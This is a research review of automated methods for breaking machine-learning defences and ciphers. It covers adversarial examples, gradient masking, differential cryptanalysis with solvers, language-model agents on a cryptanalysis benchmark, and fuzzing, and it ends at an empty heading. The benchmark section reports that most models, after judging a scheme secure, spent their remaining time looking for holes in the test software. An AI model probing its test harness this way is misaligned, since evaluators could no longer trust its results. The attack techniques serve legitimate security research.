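# Automated tools for finding flaws in machine-learning defences

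## Why a robustness claim needs an attacker, and why skilled attackers are scarce

A machine-learning defence is meant to keep a model correct or safe when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have published hundreds of defences, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models, and most come with a claim, based on measurements, about how well the defended model resists attack. To check such a claim, someone has to make a serious attempt to break the model. A few specialists have done most of this work by hand. Several groups have built tools to automate it: fixed sets of known attacks, programs that search for a suitable attack, and, more recently, agents, which are language models that write and run code in a loop to pursue a task.

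Most of the history concerns images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the example of a panda photograph that a classifier labels a gibbon, with high confidence, after a small, carefully calculated perturbation is added. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most defences either train the model on such examples, put a detector in front of it, or try to remove the perturbation from the image before classifying it.

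A claim that a model resists "small" changes is meaningless without a threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, a claim tends to be either impossible or trivial to falsify. For images, the usual limit is that no pixel's value may change by more than some $\epsilon$, often 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who can read the model's code and weights and so compute gradients. This is in keeping with security engineering, where people have long assumed that a system's design will leak and that only small, replaceable secrets such as keys will not.

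Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal.

### Attacking as optimisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in one line. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, which is high when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Training pushes the loss down. The attacker picks a change $\delta$ from the allowed set $S$ to push it up:

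$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible for all but small neural networks. An attack searches for it but may miss a worse input than the one it finds. The robust accuracy measured with an attack can therefore be higher than the true value, but not lower.

The standard way to climb is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient gives, for each coordinate of the input, how the loss responds to a tiny change there. PGD takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the allowed set if it has strayed out, and repeats:

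$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and $\Pi$ is the pulling back.

A model with three inputs is enough to show how PGD works. Its score is $w \cdot x$ with $w = (1, -2, 3)$, and it answers "yes" unless the score is negative. The input $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$ scores $0.6 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5$, so the answer is "yes", which we take to be correct. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so PGD lowers the first coordinate, raises the second and lowers the third. With steps of 0.04, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.02. A third step would move each coordinate 0.12 from its starting value, so the projection reduces the change to 0.1, giving $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$. The score is then $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, and the answer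 changes to "no".

Suppose a defence now rounds every coordinate to one decimal before scoring. The original input rounds to itself, so the defence does not reduce accuracy on it. But 0.6 nudged to 0.61 rounds back to 0.6. Small changes therefore have no effect on the score, every slope is zero, and PGD started at $x$ never moves, however many iterations it runs, so it finds no adversarial example. Yet $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$ also rounds to itself, still lies within the bound, and still scores −0.1.

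This is gradient masking, where a defence's gradients are missing or misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The defence in the example makes the model easier to fool. The undefended model's prediction flips only once each coordinate has moved by more than about 0.083, while the rounded model's flips just past 0.05, because rounding then moves each coordinate the rest of the way.

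Goodfellow and Papernot make the same point with a thought experiment about a classifier that stops reporting probabilities and gives only its top label. The attacker loses the gradient, but every image that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacker can easily work around the missing gradient by training a separate, smooth model and using adversarial examples made for it against the original classifier, which very often works. In the three-coordinate case, the undefended score can serve as the separate model.

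### Getting a gradient back

A more direct repair comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA, replaces a non-differentiable step by a smooth stand-in when computing gradients, and only then. Suppose the defence runs a preprocessor $g$ before a classifier $f$, and $g(x)$ is close to $x$, as it is for rounding or for removing noise. The attacker runs the real $g$ going forward, and going backward pretends that $g$ did nothing:

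$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

For the rounded model, this recovers the slopes $(1, -2, 3)$, and PGD flips the answer on its second step. The gradient is generally slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more iterations. Keeping the true function on the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

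Randomness can spoil a gradient as well. Suppose the defence ignored one of the three coordinates at random on each run. The gradient from a single run would be zero in that coordinate, so a step based on it would leave the coordinate unchanged. The average gradient over many runs is again proportional to $(1, -2, 3)$. Athalye and colleagues follow this average gradient, a method called expectation over transformation. Against one defence that switches neurons off at random, averaging over ten runs per step was enough.

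The last kind of gradient masking in the study comes from defences that run a long inner loop over the input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can sometimes get around this by changing variables so that the search covers only inputs the loop would leave unchanged.

### What a failed attack proves

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the networks they tested had usable gradients. On the rounded model, which has none, every run of PGD stays where it started.

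A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one. One adversarial example inside the threat model refutes a claim that the model has none there, and enough of them across a test set refute a claimed accuracy. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack was the wrong one. Random testing does not resolve this, because it can miss rare failures that an adversary would search for. As the 2019 guidelines note, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

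A robustness claim should therefore be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) explains why using a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The known attack shifts each letter back by 13, so changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security. He wrote that there were already over 200 papers on defences, and that well over half stopped attackers who could use only existing attacks.

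An evaluator can at least look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- single-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it;
- an attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate.

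The rounded model shows several of these signs. PGD stays at its starting point even when the bound is raised from 0.1 to 10. About one in 64 random points from the original box rounds to $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$, so random guessing succeeds where the gradient attack failed. Guessing is practical here because the input has only three coordinates, but it is a poor replacement for a gradient on a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case of masking, so finding none of them is weak evidence of robustness.

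### Ten detectors, then nine conference papers

In the first large demonstration, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detection schemes they took from seven recent papers. For each scheme, they wrote a new loss that is low only when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then ran a strong iterative attack on that loss. Five schemes added no robustness against these attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

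One of the ten detectors shows what the skill consists of. It runs the network repeatedly, with different neurons switched off at random each time, and flags an image if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner first folded this disagreement into the classifier as an extra "adversarial" class, which had worked elsewhere, but the detector still caught 60% of their images. The disagreement score came from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting in the loss function could balance staying close to the original against avoiding detection. They dropped that loss function and attacked many fixed copies of the network at once, each with a different set of neurons switched off. Success rose to 98%. If they had stopped at the first attempt, the detector would have looked useful. It still did better than the other nine. On colour images the attack needed a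 change about five times larger, though still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner call it the only scheme of the ten that they did not completely break.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model stated in the defence's paper. The table gives some of the results, but it does not rank the defences because datasets and bounds differ between rows.

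| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of on/off steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus training on adversarial examples | as above | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | rebuilds the image, for instance from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
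| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the image by a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding is a full-scale version of the rounding example, and BPDA removed its protection by replacing the steps with a smooth ramp. The result in the second row is worse than it looks, because training on adversarial examples gave a stronger model without the encoding than with it. The original paper's results already included a warning sign, since its white-box attack left 80% accuracy while examples carried over from a different model cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker who knows less should not do better. The random resizing paper dismissed an attack over more of the randomness as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient was enough to defeat the defence.

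The two defences that did not mask gradients both used training on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below its claimed accuracy. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on small colour images at the 0.031 bound. Honest evaluations usually produce figures like this, which look worse than a false claim of 80%.

### Few attackers, many defences

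*AutoAdvExBench* reports that, by 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues cite five attack papers for that count, four of which he wrote or co-wrote. They also searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 candidate papers on defences to adversarial examples. Their filter was deliberately loose, so the true number is lower. The refuted defences equal roughly one in fifty of the candidates, but this does not mean the rest are sound.

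Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples, covering both attacks and defences, had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, a notice from a group that now continues the list.

Attacking defences is slow partly because attackers often have to rebuild them first. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it, so they had to rebuild those schemes before attacking them. For the ICLR study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. Researchers also do not usually count breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or ten at a time, which few people can do.

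In 2019, nine researchers including Carlini, Athalye, Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry published guidelines to teach others how to test defences. They asked authors to state a precise threat model, to release code and trained models, and above all to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished. Much of the long checklist that follows consists of tests anyone can run: doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves, trying an attack that uses no gradients, applying BPDA to steps without a derivative, and averaging over randomness. The researchers also asked authors to score each input by whichever attack is most damaging to it. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

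Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", warn readers against following it blindly, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy every item. They wanted evaluators to explain why a given defence might stop existing attacks, and then to design an attack to which that reason does not apply.

The advice had a mixed effect. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports on thirteen newer defences that Carlini and three colleagues had just broken by hand. All but three of the papers had attempted an adaptive attack, which was progress. But the defences still failed in the old way, by making gradient descent difficult. Their designers knew about this problem, called gradient masking, and had argued at length that their defences avoided it, but they could not see it in their own work.

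Carlini gives three reasons why weak evaluations of defences get published. Good evaluation is hard, particularly for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Few reviewers can judge an evaluation, and the three main conferences were each receiving between fifty and a hundred defence papers, so some were bound to get no qualified reviewer. And an author who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because the negative result would be unpublishable. Better guidelines address the first cause and perhaps some of the second, but they do little about the third.

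The problem has persisted as attention has moved to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that loose evaluation held back progress even on small image perturbations, and that the problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder still to evaluate.

Software could plausibly help. Defences keep failing for the same few reasons, many of the checks are mechanical, and a program has no stake in the defence surviving. The speaker in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, also remarks that there is basically one way to generate adversarial examples, which is gradient descent. But the detector that caught 60% of the first attack was broken only because two people asked why and wrote a different loss. It is unclear whether a tool could do that part as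 well, or only the routine work around it.

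## Differential cryptanalysis: a manual attack that became a standard automated test

Cryptography had a shortage of skilled attackers long before machine learning did. Nobody should trust a new cipher until capable people have tried to break it, and designers propose more ciphers than those people can examine. Differential cryptanalysis began as an attack that a few specialists carried out by hand, but a cipher's designer can now run much of it with a short script and a solver.

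### Following a difference through a cipher

A block cipher encrypts a fixed-length block of bits under a secret key. Most block ciphers repeat a simple round many times. A round typically combines the block with some key bits by XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It then passes small groups of bits through S-boxes, which are fixed lookup tables, and moves or mixes the bits so that a change in one group spreads to others. Everything about the cipher except the key is normally public. AES, the most widely used block cipher, has 128-bit blocks, 8-bit S-boxes and at least ten rounds.

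In a differential attack, the attacker chooses plaintexts and obtains their encryptions. The values inside the cipher stay hidden, but the attacker can predict how two of them differ, as the *Differential Cryptanalysis Tutorial* explains. When the same key $k$ enters both computations, it cancels:

$$(x \oplus k) \oplus (x' \oplus k) = x \oplus x'$$

The attacker can also calculate exactly how the mixing step changes a difference. Only the S-boxes make the outcome uncertain, and an S-box is small enough to tabulate in full.

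One 3-bit S-box maps the inputs 0 through 7, in order, to 3, 6, 4, 5, 1, 7, 2 and 0. Four pairs of inputs have an XOR difference of 2 (010 in binary).

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 and 5 | 3 |
| 4 and 6 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 5 and 7 | 7 and 0 | 7 |

With each pair counted in both orders, an input difference of 2 gives an output difference of 3 in 4 of 8 cases and 7 in the other 4. An input difference of 1 is less useful to the attacker because its four pairs give four different output differences (5, 1, 6 and 2), each in 2 of 8 cases.

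A miniature cipher shows how an attacker can use this bias to recover a key. The cipher XORs the plaintext with a first key, applies the S-box, XORs with a second key, applies the S-box again and XORs with a third key. The keys are 5, 1 and 6, but the attacker does not know them. The attacker encrypts the four plaintext pairs that differ by 2 and gets the ciphertext pairs (4, 0), (5, 3), (6, 7) and (2, 1). Whatever the first key is, the difference after the first S-box must be 3 or 7, and XORing with the second key does not change it. So the attacker guesses the third key, undoes the last XOR and the last S-box for each pair, and checks whether the resulting difference is 3 or 7. All four pairs pass with the correct guess, 6, and at most two pass with any of the other seven guesses.

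Trying all the keys would be quicker for such a small cipher. In a real cipher, the attacker guesses only the bits of the last round's key that affect the predicted difference, then recovers the rest separately. The prediction also holds for only a small share of pairs, so the attacker needs many pairs before the right guess stands out. If the predicted difference appears with probability $p$, the attacker usually needs a small multiple of $1/p$ pairs.

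### Multiplying the probabilities

A characteristic, or trail, is a sequence of differences, one for each stage of the cipher. Cryptographers estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps:

$$\Pr(\Delta_0 \to \Delta_1 \to \dots \to \Delta_r) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{r} \Pr(\Delta_{i-1} \to \Delta_i)$$

In the miniature cipher, 2 becomes 7 with probability 1/2, and 7 becomes 3 with probability 1/2, so the characteristic 2 → 7 → 3 has probability 1/4. The weight of a characteristic is the number of halvings in its probability, which is 2 here. A weight of 100 means a probability of $2^{-100}$.

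Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, as if a fresh random key entered between them each time, but a real cipher uses one fixed key throughout. For 2 → 7 → 3 this makes no difference, since the probability is 1/4 under every value of the second key. For 2 → 3 → 2, multiplying gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, but the true probability is 1/4 under four of the eight possible second keys and zero under the other four. The estimate is therefore the correct average over all keys, though it doesn't match the probability for any single key. Cryptanalysts generally accept this risk and, where they can, check the prediction by running a shortened version of the cipher.

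An S-box is called active if its two inputs differ. An inactive S-box has an input difference of zero, so its output difference is always zero and it does not lower the probability of a characteristic. The number of active S-boxes therefore limits how probable a characteristic can be. If each active S-box contributes a factor of at most 1/2, a characteristic with 30 of them has probability at most $2^{-30}$, whatever the exact differences are.

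### From a secret at IBM to a design rule

IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s while working on DES, which became the United States encryption standard. According to the *Differential Cryptanalysis Tutorial*, they consulted the National Security Agency and kept the method secret because publishing it would have weakened the country's lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and presented it at the CRYPTO conference in 1990.

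Their later attack on the full 16-round DES needed $2^{47}$ chosen plaintexts, or about a petabyte of text at eight bytes each. It was faster than trying all $2^{56}$ possible keys, but few real attackers could have collected the data. DES resisted the attack this well because its designers had chosen the S-boxes with it in mind. Outsiders could not have known that, and for years they wondered why the S-boxes looked as they did.

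Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES in the late 1990s, could argue in the open. Consider a table of the AES S-box like the one above, with 256 inputs instead of 8. For any nonzero input difference, each entry is 0, 2 or 4, so no step through an active S-box has probability above $4/256 = 2^{-6}$. The mixing step works on columns of four bytes. If any byte in a column is active, at least five of the eight bytes entering and leaving the column must be active. Another step moves the bytes of each column into different columns. Together, these properties force at least 25 active S-boxes in any four rounds, so a four-round characteristic has probability at most

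$$(2^{-6})^{25} = 2^{-150}$$

A 128-bit block allows only $2^{127}$ pairs with a given difference. Even an attacker who encrypted every possible block would expect far less than one pair to follow the characteristic, and AES has at least six more rounds. The bound covers only single characteristics under the independence assumption, so it does not rule out other kinds of attack.

### Handing the search to a solver

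The AES count comes from a structure that many ciphers lack. For those ciphers, researchers have to search for the best characteristic, and the number of candidates grows quickly with each round. *Automating the Search for Cryptanalytic Attacks* (Eichlseder, 2024), a talk to cryptographers, describes how researchers began using general-purpose optimisation software for this search in 2011.

One method is mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For AES, a variable $S_{r,i,j}$ is 1 if the S-box in row $i$ and column $j$ of round $r$ is active, and 0 otherwise. A variable $M_{r,j}$ is 1 if a mixing column is active. The model is

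$$\min \sum_{r,i,j} S_{r,i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 5M_{r,j} \le \sum_i S_{r,i,(i+j) \bmod 4} + \sum_i S_{r+1,i,j} \le 8M_{r,j}$$

with the extra condition that at least one S-box in the first round is active, since otherwise the solver would return zero. For four rounds this takes 96 yes-or-no variables, and Eichlseder fits the program on one slide. The minimum is 25, the designers' figure.

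SAT solvers are used in a similar way. A SAT solver either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. An analyst encodes the cipher and uses the solver to check whether any trail has weight at most $w$. If the answer is yes for 32 and no for 31, the best trail has weight 32. The "no" is a proof about the encoded cipher, whereas a failed run of PGD proves nothing about a classifier. However, the proof is subject to any errors in the encoding, including those from the independence assumption. Both methods also have difficulty with large problems. MILP models of 8-bit S-boxes become very computationally demanding, and Eichlseder notes that SAT solvers are poor at minimising sums.

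Writing these models by hand is tedious. *CLAASP*, by Bellini, Gerault and colleagues, presents an open-source library that writes them automatically. The user describes a cipher as a graph of standard components, such as S-boxes, rotations and XORs. From that description, the library generates code to run the cipher, a range of statistical tests, and models for several kinds of solver. Its developers want the standard analyses to require almost no manual work.

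A test case arrived in August 2024, when three NSA researchers published ARADI, a cipher for encrypting computer memory, with little analysis of its security. ARADI has 128-bit blocks, a 256-bit key and 16 rounds. Bellini, Formenti and colleagues, in *CLAASPing ARADI*, entered it into the library and gave what they describe as the first outside analysis. The search for the best four-round trail takes a handful of lines of code. They ran it for increasing numbers of rounds on a machine with 240 processors:

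| Rounds | Weight of the best differential trail | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 32 | 65 seconds |
| 6 | 84 | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | 106 | 15 hours |
| 8 | 122 | over 3 days |
| 9 | 137 | over 3 days |
| 10 | 143 | over 3 days |

They report that all these weights are optimal. A trail of weight 137 is too rare to be useful on its own against a 128-bit block. But an attacker sees only the first and last differences, and many trails can share them. When Bellini and colleagues included other nine-round trails with the same first and last differences, the combined probability rose to about $2^{-125.5}$. Encrypting every possible block would then produce about three pairs with the predicted difference, where a random permutation would produce half a pair on average. This test is impractical, but it helps measure the cipher's security margin. The tool's differential and linear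 methods both reach nine of the 16 rounds, which leaves a margin of seven rounds against them.

The researchers still had to do some of the work themselves. They wrote two descriptions of ARADI, because one ran faster and the other gave more accurate probabilities. The tool found impossible differentials, which are pairs of differences that can never occur together, over seven rounds. The researchers then noticed a property of ARADI's mixing step that extended the result to eight. They also reduced the data needed for a five-round test of another kind from $2^{84}$ plaintexts to $2^{61}$ by holding half of the input bits constant.

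All these results are distinguishers, which can distinguish a shortened cipher from a random permutation but do not recover its key. Turning one into a full attack involves further choices, and Eichlseder points out that the best distinguisher does not always lead to the best attack.

### COCONUT98: a correct proof and a broken cipher

In 1998 Serge Vaudenay published COCONUT98, a cipher with a proof of security against differential attacks. It has four ordinary rounds, then a special keyed step, then four more ordinary rounds. Averaged over all keys, the middle step turns any difference into every other nonzero difference with equal probability. The proof showed that, as a result, no characteristic can cross the whole cipher with a useful average probability.

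David Wagner, who would break ten detectors of adversarial examples with Carlini nearly two decades later, broke the cipher in 1999 with about 65,000 chosen texts. His boomerang attack never needs a characteristic that crosses the middle. It works as follows:

1. Encrypt two plaintexts that differ by $\Delta$.
2. XOR both ciphertexts with a second difference, $\nabla$.
3. Decrypt the two results.
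4. Check whether the new plaintexts also differ by $\Delta$.

For any single key, the middle step of COCONUT98 always turns a given difference into the same other difference. The attacker does not need to know which one. When the characteristic for the second half holds, the change $\nabla$ has the same effect on both texts once they are decrypted back to the middle, so it cancels from the difference between them. Decrypting through the first half then turns that difference back into $\Delta$. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of good characteristics for the two halves, the boomerang succeeds with probability about $p^2q^2$. Both probabilities were high because each half had only four rounds.

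Vaudenay's proof was correct, but it bounded a quantity that Wagner's attack did not depend on. A solver searching for characteristics of the whole cipher would have given the same false reassurance. Bellini and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they introduce their library, noting that cryptographers have defined quite precisely what a cipher should achieve but test for it by checking for known weaknesses.

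### Language models as cryptanalysts

So far, finding an unknown weakness has required a person. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do it. Its 191 tasks are mostly built on candidates from four public competitions run by the United States standards body NIST. An agent gets a scheme's source code and must write a program that breaks it, for instance by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate machine holds the secrets, and the evaluators rerun the finished program against new secrets. Three of the eight researchers, including Carlini, work at Anthropic, which makes three of the five models tested.

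A practical attack was already known for 49 of the schemes. The researchers could find none for nearly all of the other 142, so they tested each at full strength and in three weakened versions. The table shows the share of tasks that each model broke in at least one of two attempts of two hours each.

| Model | Known practical attack | Easiest weakened version | Hardest weakened version | Full strength |
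|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The scores in the first column partly reflect memory. On FEAL-4, a textbook target for differential cryptanalysis, the Claude models named Biham and Shamir's attack before they had read far into the code. The last column includes full-strength breaks of 14 different schemes, but only two of those attacks exploited a flaw in the design. Ten exploited programming errors in the supplied code, and two exploited gaps in the specification.

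One of the two was in SpoC, an encryption scheme that also authenticates messages. If the message and its accompanying data are both empty, SpoC skips a scrambling step. Two well-chosen queries then reveal its internal state, and running the scheme backwards from that state gives the key. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found this attack independently. The other flaw was in KINDI, whose designers had left out a standard safeguard because they thought they had proved it unnecessary. Mythos 5 found an attack that exploits a false step in the proof. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported either flaw before.

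When the models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but run out of time to turn it into working code. On a shortened version of the cipher SIMON, Opus 4.8 concluded several times that it should use a differential attack or one other classical method, but each time it went back to a general SAT search that did not finish. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. The extra time brought few new ideas, and on full-strength schemes it mostly produced more attacks on programming errors. After judging a full-strength scheme secure, most of the models spent their remaining time looking for holes in the test software.

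In the same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme under review at NIST, and on AES with fewer rounds. Neither attack affects a system in use. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the HAWK work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use, and that people mainly managed the project and checked computations. They also had to keep the model trying. Willison (2026) reproduces some of their prompts, including a researcher's complaint that the models think the problem is impossible and "don't try".

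In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, a November preview, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) present a method to counter this reluctance. They argue that cryptanalysis suits machines unusually well because its goals are exact and a program can check an answer at once. Specialists have concentrated on a few famous standards, and tireless agents could give the neglected designs the same scrutiny. But they report that models left to themselves either give up when earlier papers call a route blocked or produce long derivations with subtle mistakes. Some agents therefore encourage others to continue, while separate referees rebuild each claim from the specification without seeing the discussion. The agents also start with shortened ciphers, on which they can test an attack by running it before extending the theory to more rounds.

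Liu and colleagues report thirteen results on AES-based hashing and on Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard. None threatens full AES or SHA-3. In the most prominent, the agents found two messages with the same 160-bit hash under a six-round version of Keccak, a public challenge that had been open since 2011. The generic method would have taken about $2^{80}$ steps and theirs took about $2^{49}$. Anyone can verify the messages in a fraction of a second. Another result uses the fact that the nonzero entries in the AES difference table are only 2 or 4, so an active S-box behaves linearly once its input and output differences are fixed. This let the agents replace much of a hard search with linear algebra. How independently the agents worked is harder to verify. After three failed phases on the Keccak challenge, a researcher falsely told the model that somebody had already solved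 it. The model then reconsidered an assumption about symmetry, which led to the attack. The researchers expect their released software to perform less well than their own runs.

### What a machine-learning defence lacks

None of these papers establishes how much of this could work for machine-learning defences, so the comparison here is an inference from the cryptographic work. A cipher gives an automated tool small public parts, an agreed margin and something to count.

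Neural networks partly meet the requirement for small, public parts. A white-box attacker can read every weight, and a single artificial neuron is often simpler than an S-box, but neurons are harder to analyse in combination. A difference passes through a cipher's key addition and mixing in the same way whatever the data are, so an analyst can follow it without knowing the values. A neuron's response to a change generally depends on its current value, so an analyst has to track those values across the whole region of allowed inputs. Some tools do this to produce certified bounds, which prove that no input within a stated distance changes the answer, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network.

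A difference table also averages over all inputs to the S-box, and an attacker who can send many plaintexts can exploit a pair that works only once in a billion tries. Robust accuracy instead depends on the worst allowed change to each image. Finding that one change rarely fools a classifier on average therefore gives little evidence about whether another change fools it on a given photograph.

CLAASP can handle more than 70 ciphers because designers build most of them from the same few operations. Machine-learning defences don't share standard parts in this way. A defence may add a preprocessor, a detector, random noise or an inner optimisation loop, often because earlier defences did not have it.

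Machine-learning defences also lack an agreed security margin. A cipher with a 128-bit key should resist every attack that takes less work than trying every key, and if analysis reaches nine of its 16 rounds, the margin is seven rounds. Designers who want more can add rounds. For image classifiers, the usual limit of 0.031 on changes to an image is a convention, and a respected defence can still fail on half the images when changes stay within it, as the method of Mądry and colleagues did. No level of robust accuracy is accepted as secure, and classifiers have no equivalent of rounds for measuring how close a defence is to failure.

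The lack of a comparable count for machine-learning defences matters most when a tool finds nothing. A minimum of 25 active S-boxes limits every characteristic, including those nobody has examined. Robust accuracy measured by running an attack gives no such guarantee about untried attacks. Certified bounds do give one, but COCONUT98 shows the need to check exactly what a proof covers.

The way cryptanalysis checks a successful attack is easier to carry over to machine-learning defences. Fluri and colleagues say cryptanalysis makes a good benchmark because it has formal specifications, automatic verification and a rule that any working attack counts. An image defence with a stated limit on pixel changes has all three. A program can measure the change, run the classifier and compare the label, so an agent attacking image defences can get feedback as definite as it would get attacking ciphers.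 Attacks on language models can rarely be checked this way, since people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues think agents do well only once someone has completely defined the security goal, and they include the security of AI systems among the areas where people still have to write that definition.

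## Dynamic analysis: fuzzing and coverage testing applied to neural networks

Static analysis looks for flaws in a program by examining its code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program on many inputs and watches for errors. Fuzzing, a common form of dynamic analysis, feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Since 2017, researchers have tried to adapt fuzzing to neural networks.

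### How a fuzzer finds a crash

A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as AFL or libFuzzer, starts with a few valid inputs, called the corpus. It picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a programmer to study. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the corpus for further changes later. It discards all other inputs.

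Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is the hexadecimal value deadbeef. That value is four bytes long, so a random guess hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that replaces one random byte per try can find it in far fewer tries if the program checks the bytes one at a time. Each correct byte then opens a new branch of the code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. If it always works from the newest input it has kept, it needs about 1,000 tries per byte, or roughly 4,000 in all.

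The method also depends on crashes being easy to recognise. A crash is an error whatever the program is for, so nobody has to specify the correct output.

### Attack libraries as dynamic tests

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their machine-learning models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools. Companies already follow a security routine for ordinary software that includes static and dynamic analysis, and the group proposed extending it to machine learning. They counted CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, all libraries of ready-made attacks, as dynamic testing to a certain degree. They hoped developers would eventually run such tests automatically whenever they changed a model. They found much less work on static analysis.

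Like dynamic analysis, an attack library runs the model and observes its failures. But it has no equivalent of coverage, so it doesn't show what its attacks left untried.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot introduce their CleverHans library and claim that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". But they also warn that testing gives only a lower bound on how often a system fails. A shared library prevents attacks from failing because of programming mistakes, but they can still fail because of masked gradients.

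### DeepXplore: neurons in place of lines of code

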